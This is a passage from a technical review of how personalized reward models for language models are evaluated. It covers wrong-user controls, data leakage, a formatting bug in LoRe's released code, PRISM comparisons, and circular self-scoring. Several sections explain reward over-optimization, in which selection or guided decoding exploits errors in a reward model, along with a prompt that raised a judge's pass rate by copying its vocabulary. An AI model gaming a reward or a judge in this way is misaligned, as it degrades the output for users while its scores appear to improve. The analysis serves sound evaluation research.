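| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

Adapting to the new user never helped. With five or ten pairs, the deviation from the shared weights mostly fitted noise, and these users would have been better off without it. But the differences are about as large as the variation over three runs, so the table is stronger evidence that adaptation didn't help than that it hurt.

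The part of the gain that users share holds only within a dataset. When Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves, the weights learned from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own weights did (67.0% against 67.2%). But weights learned from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the original reward model's 63.6% on the same pairs. A gain over the unadapted baseline can therefore reflect the participants, prompts and response styles of one dataset rather than universal or individual preferences.

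LoRe scored 3.2 points lower than the original reward model on Community Alignment. It had memorized its training pairs, predicting 99.5% of the training choices correctly but only 61% of the held-out ones. Reward Basis Decomposition scored 72.5% and 67%. None of the held-out gap of more than six points between these two personalized methods came from modeling individual users better, so beating another personalized method is not evidence of a user-specific gain.

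### Can the method find personal tastes at all?

A method may find no personal tastes because it is unable to detect them. Eldagla and colleagues checked for this with the 60 simulated users mentioned earlier, for whom personal weights reached 91% accuracy and a single set of weights 52%. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the pairs, so no single set of weights could match all their preferences. A user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's, averaged over four runs, while the difference was about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment.

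The simulated users supplied far more pairs than real PRISM users do, so a second check used PRISM's own responses with 15 pairs per user. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction in the embedding space and removed the difference between each pair's two responses along it. They then added an artificial difference that one group of users liked and the other disliked. Held-out accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial taste to 83% with it. Personal weights reached 88%, compared with 57% for a single set shared by all users. Fifteen pairs are therefore enough to learn a taste of this strength.

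However, the artificial taste was strong. Even in the weaker of the two reported versions, the artificial difference was half as long as the typical difference between two real responses. If a real difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, each direction would carry about 1/64 of its length, so the artificial taste was roughly 32 times as prominent as an arbitrary direction. Real tastes probably lie along more prominent directions than an arbitrary one, but many could still be too faint for the method to detect. Planting weaker and weaker tastes until the method failed would show how strong a real taste could be without being detected.

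### Why a wrong-user control needs a second comparison

Even if the wrong-user control had shown a large difference on real data, that would not have established a benefit. An example comes from recommender systems for short videos, which combine a stored profile of the user with information about a video's images, sound or text. Some also give each user personal weights for these channels, on the theory that one person cares about the visuals and another about the music. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of computing personal weights with a single set of weights for everyone.

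On a dataset of 27,285 users, one method ranked videos 0.7 points less accurately with personal weights than with a single set shared by all users. Swapping in another user's weights lowered accuracy by a further 4.6 points. The method computed each user's weights from the same profile that it used to predict the user's tastes, so training had fitted the weights and the profile to each other, and a swap broke that fit. When Zheng and colleagues computed the weights from a separate profile, swapping them made almost no difference, and personal weights still had no consistent advantage.

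A personal adapter could behave the same way if a developer trains it together with other parts of a user's model. Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting both the loss from a swap and the gain over the best non-personalized alternative, because a user-specific gain requires both. They also planted artificial preferences of four strengths in their data. Their test detected even the weakest, and the result became clearer as the strength increased, so a measurement failure is unlikely to explain the absence of a consistent benefit.

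### The formatting error in LoRe's code

Before Eldagla and colleagues could compare LoRe with their own method, they had to fix the bug in its published code that stored chosen responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists. When a template inserted both into a conversation, a chosen response appeared as

Paris is the capital of France.

and a rejected one as

['Lyon is the capital of France.']

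The held-out pairs also contained the brackets and quotation marks, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. The held-out accuracy of about 98% should have been a warning, because people often contradict their own choices. LoRe's scoring functions had also all converged on the same direction, which encoded the formatting. A wrong-user control would have exposed the problem, because any other user's model would also have scored about 98%.

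Accuracy fell to about 59% when both responses were formatted as plain text. Eldagla and colleagues also removed 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected response, which the code had represented as an empty pair of brackets. They also fixed an unrelated fault in the unadapted baseline, where the code had loaded an arbitrary internal part of the original reward model instead of the part that produces its score. A comparison with such a baseline gives little evidence about the benefit of further training.

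The formatting error almost certainly affected PRISM. Corrected LoRe matched the original reward model at about 59%, and that model scores 59.0% on PRISM and 63.6% on Community Alignment. Eldagla and colleagues also had to discard their first set of PRISM embeddings because of the error. Rezk and colleagues separately warn that the released code does not reproduce LoRe's PRISM results because of problems in data preparation, and they cite an issue report in the code's public repository.

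The bug's effect on the published results is less clear. Bose and colleagues report 71.0% accuracy for LoRe on PRISM, not 98%, and 62.5% for a pooled reward model. According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the bug affected the published numbers. But a pooled model trained on the same files should have exploited the brackets too, and 62.5% is about what pooled models score on clean data. The published gain of 8.5 points is therefore unreliable, although the bug as described does not fully explain it.

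### Responses that appear in both training and test pairs

Brackets give every user's model the same advantage, so a wrong-user control reveals them. The control can miss a different leak, in which the same responses appear in both training and test pairs. Suppose Ana rates four answers to one question, from best to worst, as A, B, C and D, which form six pairs. If a random split puts A over B, B over C and C over D in the training data, a model can memorize a score for each answer and correctly predict that Ana prefers A to C, without learning anything that would help with her next question.

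Another user's model never trained on Ana's four answers, so it does worse on this pair. This difference looks exactly like a user-specific gain. The unadapted baseline doesn't benefit from the leak. A pooled model can memorize answers too, but when several people judge the same answers differently, only a model with personal weights can store a separate ranking for each person. LoRe's 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs suggests how much such a model can memorize without constraints.

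The remedy is to hold out each question together with all its answers. Eldagla and colleagues held out entire conversation turns for real users and entire prompts for simulated ones. Ryan and colleagues divide each user's history by conversation, which has the same effect.

Simulated data can contain another leak. If a language model writes separate responses for each simulated user, and each user always prefers the response written for them, a reward model can predict the preferences just by recognizing text written for a simulated user. One set of weights shared by all users could do that, and its accuracy would look like successful personalization. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by having all 60 simulated users judge the same pool of responses.

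### Pooled and personalized models on PRISM

Several groups have compared personalized reward models with a pooled one on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues trained seven personalized reward models on real PRISM choices, starting from a small language model, and tested them on 139 new users. The personalized models predicted between 52.8% and 74.3% of choices correctly, compared with 77.9% for a pooled model.

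These figures come from only one test pair per user, because another part of the study took too much computation to use more. On all test pairs from the same users, which are the better guide, the pooled model still came out ahead, with 64.5% against 62.7% for the best personalized model. The pooled model scored 13 points lower than it had on the single pairs. Sampling error alone would not explain that drop, because the standard error is about four points for 139 pairs and a true accuracy of 64.5%. All nine models that Rezk and colleagues tested in both ways scored higher on the single pairs, which suggests that those pairs were easier than the rest.

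The measured gain also depends on which pooled model is used as the baseline. Rezk and colleagues trained a second pooled model, which averages a reward over all the words of a response instead of scoring the response at its end. It scored 59.2% on the full test set. The best personalized model scored 3.5 points higher than this model but 1.8 points lower than the better pooled model. Developers should therefore put as much effort into tuning the pooled model as the personalized one.

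*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same user filter and number of random divisions into seen and unseen users as the LoRe paper. LoRe scored 63.0%, eight points below its published result, and a pooled model scored 64.4%. None of the earlier personalized methods beat the pooled model. The paper's own method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns a starting point from which a user's weights need only a small adjustment. It scored 64.9%, 0.5 points above the pooled model. A version built on a newer reward model gained 0.9 points, but the newer model may account for part of that. A better starting point could also raise accuracy for all users, so without a wrong-user control, even the 0.5-point gain may not be specific to the user.

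The table compares these results. For Rezk and colleagues, who ran two versions of LoRe, it shows the better one.

| Study | Original reward model | Pooled model | LoRe | Best other personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 58.0% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 64.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | 59.5% | 64.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Rezk and colleagues, one pair per user | – | 77.9% | 67.2% | 74.3% |
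| Rezk and colleagues, all pairs | – | 64.5% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 59.0% | 63.3% | About 59% | – |

Excluding the single-pair test, pooled models scored between 62.5 and 64.5% in all four studies, although the studies split the data differently and one used a different base model. LoRe's scores ranged from 59 to 71%. Pooling PRISM's choices appears to raise the original reward model's accuracy by about four or five percentage points. Published methods that also add personal weights have rarely gained more than one further point under matched conditions.

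A published gain may also come from predicting simulated opinions, as it can with PReF, the best personalized model in Rezk and colleagues' test. PReF predicts a user's opinion of a pair of responses from other users' opinions of the same pair. PRISM has no such shared judgments because each participant had their own conversations. The PReF paper therefore used GPT-4o-mini to simulate them from descriptions of users, with 50 opinions for each of 1,809 response pairs. A gain on that version of PRISM measures how well PReF predicts GPT-4o-mini's simulated opinions. When Rezk and colleagues retrained PReF on the participants' own choices, it was less accurate than the pooled model.

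Separate reward models for individual users can have the same difficulty outside PRISM. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) used reward models to choose among candidate product reviews in *LongLaMP*, a collection of longer writing tasks, and models trained on one user each did worse than a single global model. On a task of writing paper titles, however, the global model was no better than choosing at random. A pooled baseline can be so weak that beating it is little evidence of a gain specific to the user.

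### Evidence for individual differences

Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover. They used one base reward model and looked only for tastes that correspond to a fixed direction in its embeddings. A taste for jokes in small talk but not in medical advice may not correspond to such a direction. The base model was also trained on pooled preferences, so its embeddings may have lost distinctions that matter to only a few people. Even for simulated users with strong tastes, the method matched only about half of them to their own direction. P-GenRM, which generates written reasoning about what a user wants, could detect tastes that this method misses, and its gain on PRISM is consistent with that.

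Personalized models also clearly outperform pooled models on some datasets. On Reddit TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues found that LoRe predicted 82.6% of choices and PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users, predicted 87.0%, compared with 73.7% for the pooled model. These gains of 9 and 13 points are very unlikely to come from sampling error. The ten training users made about 2,100 choices each, many times more than a PRISM participant, and Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in this dataset as simple, binary style preferences. Personal weights may need this much data, or preferences this simple, to be useful.

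Other tests on TL;DR show smaller gains. Bose and colleagues found that LoRe beat a pooled model by 5.6 points with 100 choices from each of 20 users, but by only 2.8 points with 150 choices, because the pooled model improved faster. Cai and colleagues repeated the test and found gains of only 0.5 points at both sizes. Their pooled model scored 67.8% with 100 choices per user, compared with 60.0% in the original study, so some of LoRe's original gain may have come from a weak baseline. The same could be true of Rezk and colleagues' result, since their reward model was very small.

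Bose and colleagues report that on PersonalLLM, LoRe beats a pooled model by 7.4 points when the simulated users differ strongly and by 2.8 points when they are similar. Real personalization should produce this pattern. But LoRe has an advantage here that it would not have with people, because PersonalLLM defines each user as a weighted sum of existing reward models, which is almost exactly what LoRe assumes.

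*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had made at least 25 comparisons. It then correlated each user's ranking with the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With Elo, the rating system used in chess, the average correlation was 0.43. With the Bradley–Terry formula it was 0.04, and for 57% of users it was below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for most people.

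Much of this disagreement could be noise. The average user asked 59 questions, so each of the 20 models appeared in only about six of that user's comparisons. A win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, even users with identical tastes would produce rankings that correlate with the true ranking at about 0.6. The observed correlation of 0.43 is lower, so users' tastes may also differ, but it is much closer to 0.6 than to 1.

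The correlation of 0.04 is harder to interpret. It comes from the same votes as the 0.43, so people's tastes alone cannot explain it. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry formula is more sensitive to individual preferences. Instability is at least as plausible an explanation, because a model that wins or loses all of a user's few comparisons has no finite Bradley–Terry score, and the order of several such models is arbitrary.

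Gârbacea and colleagues' stronger evidence is that a user's questions help predict the user's ranking, which should not be possible if the rankings were pure noise. A network given the topics and writing style of a user's questions predicted Elo scores with 35% less error than the average ranking did, and Bradley–Terry scores with 12% less. The test included only 18 users, who were also used to choose the network's design, so the improvement for new users is probably smaller.

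A real difference between users' rankings of chatbots does not necessarily mean that they need personal reward models. Someone who mostly asks for code and someone who mostly asks for stories could prefer different chatbots while agreeing about every individual answer. A pooled reward model takes the question as input, so it can learn which answer is better code or a better story without knowing who asked. Comparing the rankings of people who asked similar questions would help separate differences in taste from differences in topic. Ranking the chatbots twice for each user, once from each half of that user's votes, would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

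## Per-user reward scores and circular evaluation

Held-out accuracy tests a reward model on responses that already exist, but users receive new text. A per-user reward score is an attempt to measure how good that text is for the user. The researcher gives the same prompts to the personalized model and the baseline, scores both sets of responses with the user's reward model r_u, and computes

reward-score gain for user u = average over prompts x of [r_u(x, personalized response) − r_u(x, baseline response)].

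Averaging over users then gives one number for the whole study. Scoring is fast because nobody has to read the responses. In *Test-Time Personalization*, scoring a response took about 2 milliseconds, while writing one took 1.5 seconds. But developers commonly use the same reward model to steer the text and to score it, so the measured gain can be large even if the reward model contains no information about the user.

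### Why rewards have no common unit

The gain is a difference between rewards, so a reward model's arbitrary zero doesn't affect it, but the model's scale does. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the user picks the higher-scoring response. This would make gains comparable across users if every reward model fitted its user well, but many don't when there are few choices per user. Suppose Ana picked the shorter answer in all ten of her training pairs. Once her reward model scores those answers higher, increasing its scale always makes her choices more probable under the model, and only a penalty or early stopping limits the increase. Rezk and colleagues found that even reward models trained with the same algorithm can produce rewards of different magnitudes, so they chose the strength of guidance, λ, separately for each model.

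Differences in reward scale between users can decide whether a study finds an average gain or loss. Suppose that Ana's rewards have a standard deviation of 5 over a fixed set of responses, and those of another user, Ben, have a standard deviation of 0.5. Personalization raises Ana's average reward by 2 and lowers Ben's by 0.5. The average raw gain is positive, at +0.75, because Ana's rewards are on a larger scale. Dividing each gain by the user's own standard deviation gives +0.4 for Ana and −1.0 for Ben, so the average standardized gain is −0.3.

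Standardizing gives every user's rewards the same spread, but people may not care equally about the differences between responses. If Ben is almost indifferent, his model's small rewards may be mostly noise, and dividing by 0.5 makes that noise count as much as Ana's strong tastes. The result also depends on the responses used to compute the standard deviation. If they are all alike, the standard deviation is small and any gain looks large, so a study should use the same reference responses for every method it compares.

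### How selection exploits errors in a reward model

Reward over-optimization means raising a reward model's score past the point where true quality stops improving. Suppose that Ana likes short answers that still contain every step. Her reward model has learned only part of this taste, and gives its highest rewards to curt answers that leave steps out. The language model writes three kinds of answer:

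| Kind of answer | Share of answers | True value to Ana | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Short and complete | 8% | 7 | 7 |
| Curt and incomplete | 2% | 3 | 9 |

Best-of-N sampling returns a curt answer whenever the N drafts include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. Otherwise it returns a short and complete answer if there is one.

| Drafts (N) | Chance of a curt answer | Average reward | Average true value |
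|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 8% | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 28% | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| 64 | 73% | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| 512 | 100% | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Selecting from more drafts helps Ana up to about 11, because good short answers are more common than curt ones. Beyond that, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, and with 64 drafts, selection leaves her worse off than no selection. The reward model is exactly right about 98% of answers, so this fault would barely lower its held-out accuracy.

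*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall in quality as common in best-of-N sampling, but it is not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible curves, in which true quality rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. Which one occurs depends on where the errors are. For example, Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if a reward model overrates every response by the same amount, its ranking is still correct and extra drafts do no damage.

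Even a reward model with no systematic error overstates the gain. Suppose its reward is the true value plus a random error, both normally distributed with equal variance. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts tends to have a positive error. On average, its reward is 2.5 standard deviations of true value above that of a typical draft, but its true value is only 1.25 above. Half of the measured gain is therefore error, an effect known as the winner's curse.

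Reward-guided decoding can exploit a reward model's errors at every token. Suppose the language model is halfway through an answer for Ana. It gives a 60% probability to a token that starts the next step and a 5% probability to one that ends the answer, so their log-probabilities are about −0.5 and −3.0. Ana's reward model overrates brevity, so it gives the first token a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 2. If decoding adds the reward to the log-probability with weight λ = 1, the totals are −0.5 and −1.0, and the answer continues. With λ = 2, they are −0.5 and +1.0, and the answer stops with half the steps missing.

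A long answer gives the reward model hundreds of chances to make such an error. Guided decoding can combine many unlikely tokens into text that the language model would almost never have produced, whereas best-of-N sampling returns a complete answer that the language model wrote unaided.

### Why the same model should not select and score

Scoring the output with the reward model that selected it is circular. In Ana's example, the researcher would see the reward rise from 5.2 to 9.0 and report a large gain. If the reward model assigned every response a random number, the best of 16 drafts would still beat a new, unselected response in 16 of 17 comparisons (94%), and its reward would be about 1.8 standard deviations higher on average.

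The wrong-user control does not reveal this problem. If Ben has his own random-number model, Ana's model scores the response selected for her 1.8 standard deviations above average and the one selected for Ben at about average. The gap looks like a user-specific gain, although neither model contains any information about either person. The control is informative only if the scores come from something that did not select the responses.

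Personalization through prompts can have the same problem. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised the pass rate from a judge model from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its task. A developer who keeps rewriting a user's stored profile until a score goes up could get a similar result.

### Pref-LaMP and overlap with the user's own text

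Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark called Pref-LaMP to evaluate personalized text without a reward model. It is based on the LaMP task of writing a research paper's title from its abstract. It has 485 training users and 126 test users, with about 49 preference pairs each. The chosen response is the title the researcher wrote, and the rejected one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. Rezk and colleagues first had a language model write the rejected titles, but simple classifiers could detect the machine-written text, so they switched to human titles.

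The preference pairs are a weak test of personal taste. The two titles in each pair belong to different papers, so a model can often tell them apart by subject without information about the author. A pooled reward model was right on 85.0% of pairs, the same as the best personalized one. Pref-LaMP is more useful because it includes the real titles, which researchers can compare with the titles a steered model writes.

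They make this comparison with ROUGE, a family of measures of word overlap. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Suppose the real title is "Learning to summarize from human feedback" and the model writes "Training summarizers with human feedback". The titles share two words, which is 40% of the model's five words and 33% of the author's six. The usual ROUGE-1 score is the harmonic mean of these percentages, which is 36 out of 100. "Learning to summarize from human preferences" would score 83. The model's title has nearly the same meaning as the real one, but it gets less than half the score of this alternative.

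A reward model cannot raise this score just by rating its own output highly. But similarity to a paper's title is a narrow test of what a reader wants. It measures imitation of something a person wrote, and people may ask a chatbot for a title because they want a better one than their own. Each paper also has only one correct title, although its author might have been happy with several others. Much of the overlap comes from the paper's topic rather than the author's style. A small drop in ROUGE is therefore weak evidence of harm, but a drop of ten or more points suggests something went wrong with the text.

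### Self-judged win rates

Rezk and colleagues steered language models of four sizes with nine reward models, then used each reward model to compare the titles it had guided with unguided ones. Three of the reward models were trained on pooled data and treat all users alike. The other six are personalized. The table shows the results for the largest language model, with 7 billion parameters. MPU is a simple method that gives each user a small network, and VPL is variational preference learning.

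| Reward model | Personalized | Self-judged win rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | No | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| GenARM | No | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| Pooled, averaged over words | No | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRe-Alt | Yes | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| LoRe | Yes | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg | Yes | 69.9% | 45.9 |
| MPU | Yes | 61.5% | 45.6 |
| PReF | Yes | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | Yes | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| None (unguided) | – | – | 45.5 |

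The pooled reward model rated its guided titles above the unguided ones in 99.9% of cases, but their overlap with the real titles was only half a point higher. LoRe's titles had the same overlap, but its self-judged win rate was 73.7%. Self-judged win rates therefore provide little information about the text, and here they would also have made the pooled model look far better than most personalized ones.

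LoRe-Alt is a version of LoRe that alternates between updating the shared and personal parts. It had the highest self-judged win rate of the personalized models, but its titles overlapped less with the real ones than unguided titles did (41.1 against 45.5). The standard deviation across its training runs was 8.4 points, though. Two runs at about 46 and one at about 31 would give the same average and spread, so guidance may not have lowered overlap in a typical run. VPL's guidance lowered the average overlap and did not even raise VPL's own reward. This can happen because guided decoding chooses tokens by the reward of unfinished text, which may not lead to a high reward for the finished title.

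The best personalized reward model did no better than the pooled one, so this test showed no sign of a user-specific gain from reward guidance. Putting the user's most relevant past preferences in the prompt worked better and reached 48.9. That gain may not be user-specific either, because examples from another researcher in the same field could also help, and Rezk and colleagues did not report a wrong-user control. With the smallest language model, the same examples slightly lowered the overlap.

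### Policy accuracy

Rezk and colleagues also wanted to know whether an accurate reward model is still accurate when it guides a language model. They defined policy accuracy, which uses the same held-out pairs as ordinary accuracy but scores each response the way guided decoding does:

score of response y = sum over its tokens of [log-probability of the token + λ × reward of the text so far].

A prediction is correct if the response the user chose has the higher total. Policy accuracy therefore reflects the language model's own tendencies and the reward model's errors on unfinished text. It may also depend on length, because each extra token adds another negative log-probability, which puts long responses at a disadvantage. The unguided model's score is instead averaged per token, and this mismatch could explain part of the difference between guided and unguided accuracy.

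On Reddit TL;DR, LoRe predicted 82.6% of choices by itself and about 81% when combined with a language model. MPU fell from 76.8% to between 50 and 55%, below the 62 to 65% that the unguided language models reached. Rezk and colleagues compared the ranking of all methods by reward model accuracy with their ranking by policy accuracy. They used Kendall's tau, the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR, depending on the language model, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. A tau of 0.08 means that the method with the more accurate reward model also had the higher policy accuracy in 54% of pairs, and a tau of 0.31 means 66%.

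These correlations are imprecise because only eight methods on TL;DR have both scores. Tau has a standard error of about 0.29 for two unrelated rankings of eight methods, so the true relationship could be moderately strong. The MPU result is more convincing because it shows that a reward model can predict choices well and still make the language model worse at ranking responses.

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses, not new text. On Pref-LaMP, none of reward-model accuracy, policy accuracy and the self-judged win rate predicted which methods would write titles closest to the real ones (tau between −0.19 and −0.02). Rezk and colleagues suggest that the negative values point to reward hacking, but with nine methods, values this small could easily be due to chance. Six of the nine also had ROUGE-1 scores within a point of each other at the largest size, so their order is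 partly arbitrary. The clearest evidence is that PReF was right on 51% of pairs and the pooled model on 85%, yet their titles had almost the same overlap with the real ones (45.8 and 46.0).

*Personalized RewardBench* reports a similar test with a different measure of quality. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and a separate language model checked the picks against the user's written rubric. The quality of the picks had a rank correlation of 0.09 with the reward models' accuracy on pairs from PRISM, and 0.26 with their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark. The paper concludes that its benchmark predicts performance much better. But the published correlations are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few, neither 0.09 nor 0.26 is distinguishable from zero. The benchmark also has an advantage in this test, because the same rubrics define both its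 correct answers and the quality of the picks.

### When more candidates help

*Test-Time Personalization* examines when drawing more candidates improves the chosen text. A language model with access to a user's past writing produced up to 30 drafts of a headline, title, abstract, review or post, and a reward model picked one. The quality of a draft was its ROUGE overlap with the text the user actually wrote. If the reward model is equally reliable for good and bad drafts, the expected quality of its pick is about

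μ + ρ × σ × c × √(ln N),

where μ is the average quality of a draft, σ is how much quality varies, ρ is the correlation between reward and quality, and c is a constant. More drafts help only if ρ is positive, and the benefit soon slows down. Going from 5 to 30 drafts increases it by only 45%.

The paper identifies two reasons for a low correlation. The reward model may give all of a user's drafts nearly the same reward, which the paper calls user-level collapse, or it may rank the drafts for a prompt roughly backwards, which the paper calls query-level reward hacking. On headlines, a pooled reward model collapsed for 33% of users and ranked drafts backwards for 45% of the other users' prompts. The good and bad rankings nearly cancelled out. When the language model's prompt included a description of the user and examples of the user's writing, choosing among 30 drafts with this reward model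 gave an overlap of 0.316, compared with 0.376 for a random choice.

In the same test, ordinary reward models for individual users reached 0.460, while a perfect choice would have reached 0.594. The paper then trained the individual models to predict an uncertainty along with each score, so that drafts whose quality was hard to predict counted less in training. These models achieved 51 to 84% of the improvement a perfect choice would have brought, depending on the task. The paper did not train a pooled model the same way, so some of the improvement may be due to the training method rather than personalization.

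The evaluation is also partly circular, because the reward models were trained to predict ROUGE and then evaluated with ROUGE. The test used new prompts, so the models could not rely on memorized answers, but they could still learn quirks of ROUGE that don't matter to readers. The size of the gain on headlines is also uncertain. The same score of 0.179 is reported as a 39% improvement over random choice in one comparison and a 15.5% improvement in another, because the random baselines differ. Measured by similarity in meaning, the improvement was only about 5%, from 0.372 to 0.392.

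The paper also tried language models as judges in place of the trained reward models. One judge read a description of the user, compared headlines in pairs, and agreed with ROUGE 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. A stronger judge rated each headline from 1 to 10, and its ratings correlated with ROUGE at only 0.10. The paper concludes that general-purpose language models cannot capture a user's style from limited history. But the stronger judge placed the user's real headline among the top five of 30 in 35% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. It may therefore have detected something about the user that word overlap does not measure.

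### Reward models as simulated users

With simulated users, researchers know the true preferences and can score new text without circularity. Barreto and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling this way. Their personalized reward model and a pooled one each picked from the same set of up to 40 responses, and the picks were compared using the simulated user's actual scoring rule. The personalized model won more often, and its advantage grew with the number of responses. Choosing from more responses can therefore help when a reward model has learned the right preferences. However, these users' preferences were unusually easy to learn because their scores were weighted sums of features, the same form the personalized model uses.

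In PersonalLLM, each simulated user is a mixture of reward models. Zollo and colleagues gave a chatbot a few examples of responses that a user had scored highly, then scored its new response with that user's reward function. The chatbot never had access to the function, so the test was not directly circular. But not all of its gain over the unadapted baseline came from personalization. Its score rose even when the examples were the user's least favorite responses, falsely labeled as favorites. This is probably because stronger language models had written the examples, so the chatbot could improve by imitating them regardless of the user's tastes.

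Zollo and colleagues also gave 1,000 of their simulated users survey questions that real people had answered. The distribution of the simulated users' answers was closer to that of the US population than the answers of language models in an earlier study were. This suggests that the simulated population is realistic as a whole, but it doesn't show that individual simulated users resemble real people.

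Simulated users made from reward models may also be too similar to one another. Barreto and colleagues point out that these models tend to agree because they learned from many people's pooled choices. They expect personalization to have a larger advantage with the real people who made those choices. However, Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights added almost nothing on PRISM and Community Alignment, which does not support that expectation.

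A test with PersonalLLM becomes circular again if the method guides its text generation with one of the ten reward models used to build the simulated users. A different reward model trained on much of the same data could cause a milder version of the problem.

### Scoring with an independent reward model

For real users, a partial remedy is to train two reward models, one to steer the text and one to score it. In the earlier example with 16 drafts, the selecting model measured a gain of 2.5 when the true gain was 1.25. A second model that is equally accurate, with errors unrelated to the first model's, measures 1.25 on average, because the errors that raised the selected draft's score in the first model do not affect the second. If the two models share half of their error variance, the second measures about 1.9, so half of the inflation remains.

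Two reward models for the same user are likely to share many errors. They may start from the same language model, learn from the same pooled data, or be fitted to the same choices, including ones the user would not repeat. Reward models combined in an ensemble can also share errors, and *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Training the two models on separate choices helps but leaves less data for each. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, so each model would have nine or ten. A better design also uses a different base model for scoring.

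An independent reward model must also be accurate enough to detect a gain. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to predict human ratings of personalized responses, but their predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. With a scorer this weak, a real improvement can look close to zero. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so even a perfect model of the average annotator would not match any one person's ratings exactly. The paper recommends that, ideally, users judge the responses personalized for them.

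## Win rates against a non-personalized model

A win rate can avoid the circularity of reward scores, because the judge can be the user, or at least a model that had no part in producing the responses. However, a personalized response can win for many reasons unrelated to the user, such as a weak baseline or a judge's bias toward long answers.

### From verdicts to a win rate

The researcher gives the same prompt to the personalized model and the baseline, shuffles the two responses, and shows them to a judge without revealing which model wrote which. The judge picks one or declares a tie. A human judge can be the user or an outside annotator. A language model judge needs some information about the user, because otherwise it can only pick the response that is better in general.

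Studies turn these verdicts into a number in different ways. If the personalized model has W wins, T ties and L losses, the three common formulas are

- ties as half wins: (W + T/2) / (W + T + L)
- decided comparisons only: W / (W + L)
- wins out of everything: W / (W + T + L).

The win rate depends on how evaluators count ties. If the personalized model has 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses, its win rate is 60% when ties count as half wins, 64% when they are left out, and 45% when they count as losses. The 45% figure makes the personalized model look worse than the non-personalized one, although it won almost twice as often as it lost. Leaving out ties can exaggerate the gain. Nine wins, 86 ties and five losses also give 64%, but the user would rarely have cared which response appeared. Counting ties as half wins gives 52%, which describes that result better.

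Some studies instead report the win-loss ratio W/L, where 1 means no gain. A ratio of r means that the personalized model won r / (1 + r) of the decided comparisons, so a ratio of 1.79 is a win rate of 1.79 / 2.79, or 64%, excluding ties. Similarly, a win rate of 67% excluding ties is a ratio of about 2. A win rate that counts ties as half wins can't be calculated from the ratio alone, because it also depends on how many ties there were.

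### Noise, clustered users and selected settings

Suppose a personalized model wins 55% of 300 independent comparisons. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the same standard error formula used for accuracy, is about 49 to 61%, which includes 50%, so the model may have no advantage. A study needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

The correction for several comparisons from the same user also applies here. If 15 users each made 20 of the 300 comparisons, and the correlation between one user's verdicts is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The interval widens to about 45 to 65%.

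Language model judges also add noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on the same comparisons at temperature 0, which should make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Some verdicts still changed between runs, although the same model won overall every time. Repeating each judgment and averaging the results reduces this noise but cannot make up for having too few users.

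The winner's curse also applies when a developer tries many settings and reports the best one. If 20 settings all have a true win rate of 50% and are each tested on a separate set of 300 comparisons, each result has a standard error of 2.9 points. The highest result is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the developer would expect to report a win rate of about 55% for a setting that is no better than the non-personalized model. Testing all the settings on the same prompts reduces this bias because it makes their errors more alike. Choosing the setting on one group of users and measuring its win rate on another removes the bias.

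### Weak baselines and extra work

A win rate against the original model reflects everything that the adaptation changed. Suppose the personalized model beats the original model 64% of the time, and a population-tuned model beats it 62% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the personalized model would beat the population-tuned one only about 52% of the time. Nearly all of its 14-point advantage over the original model would then come from training that was not specific to individual users.

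Headline win rates often compare a personalized model with an unadapted one. For example, *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* reports that responses based on a written summary of the user beat default GPT-4o responses 72% to 28%. The summary could help because it describes that particular user, or because it prompts the model to write in a way that most people like.

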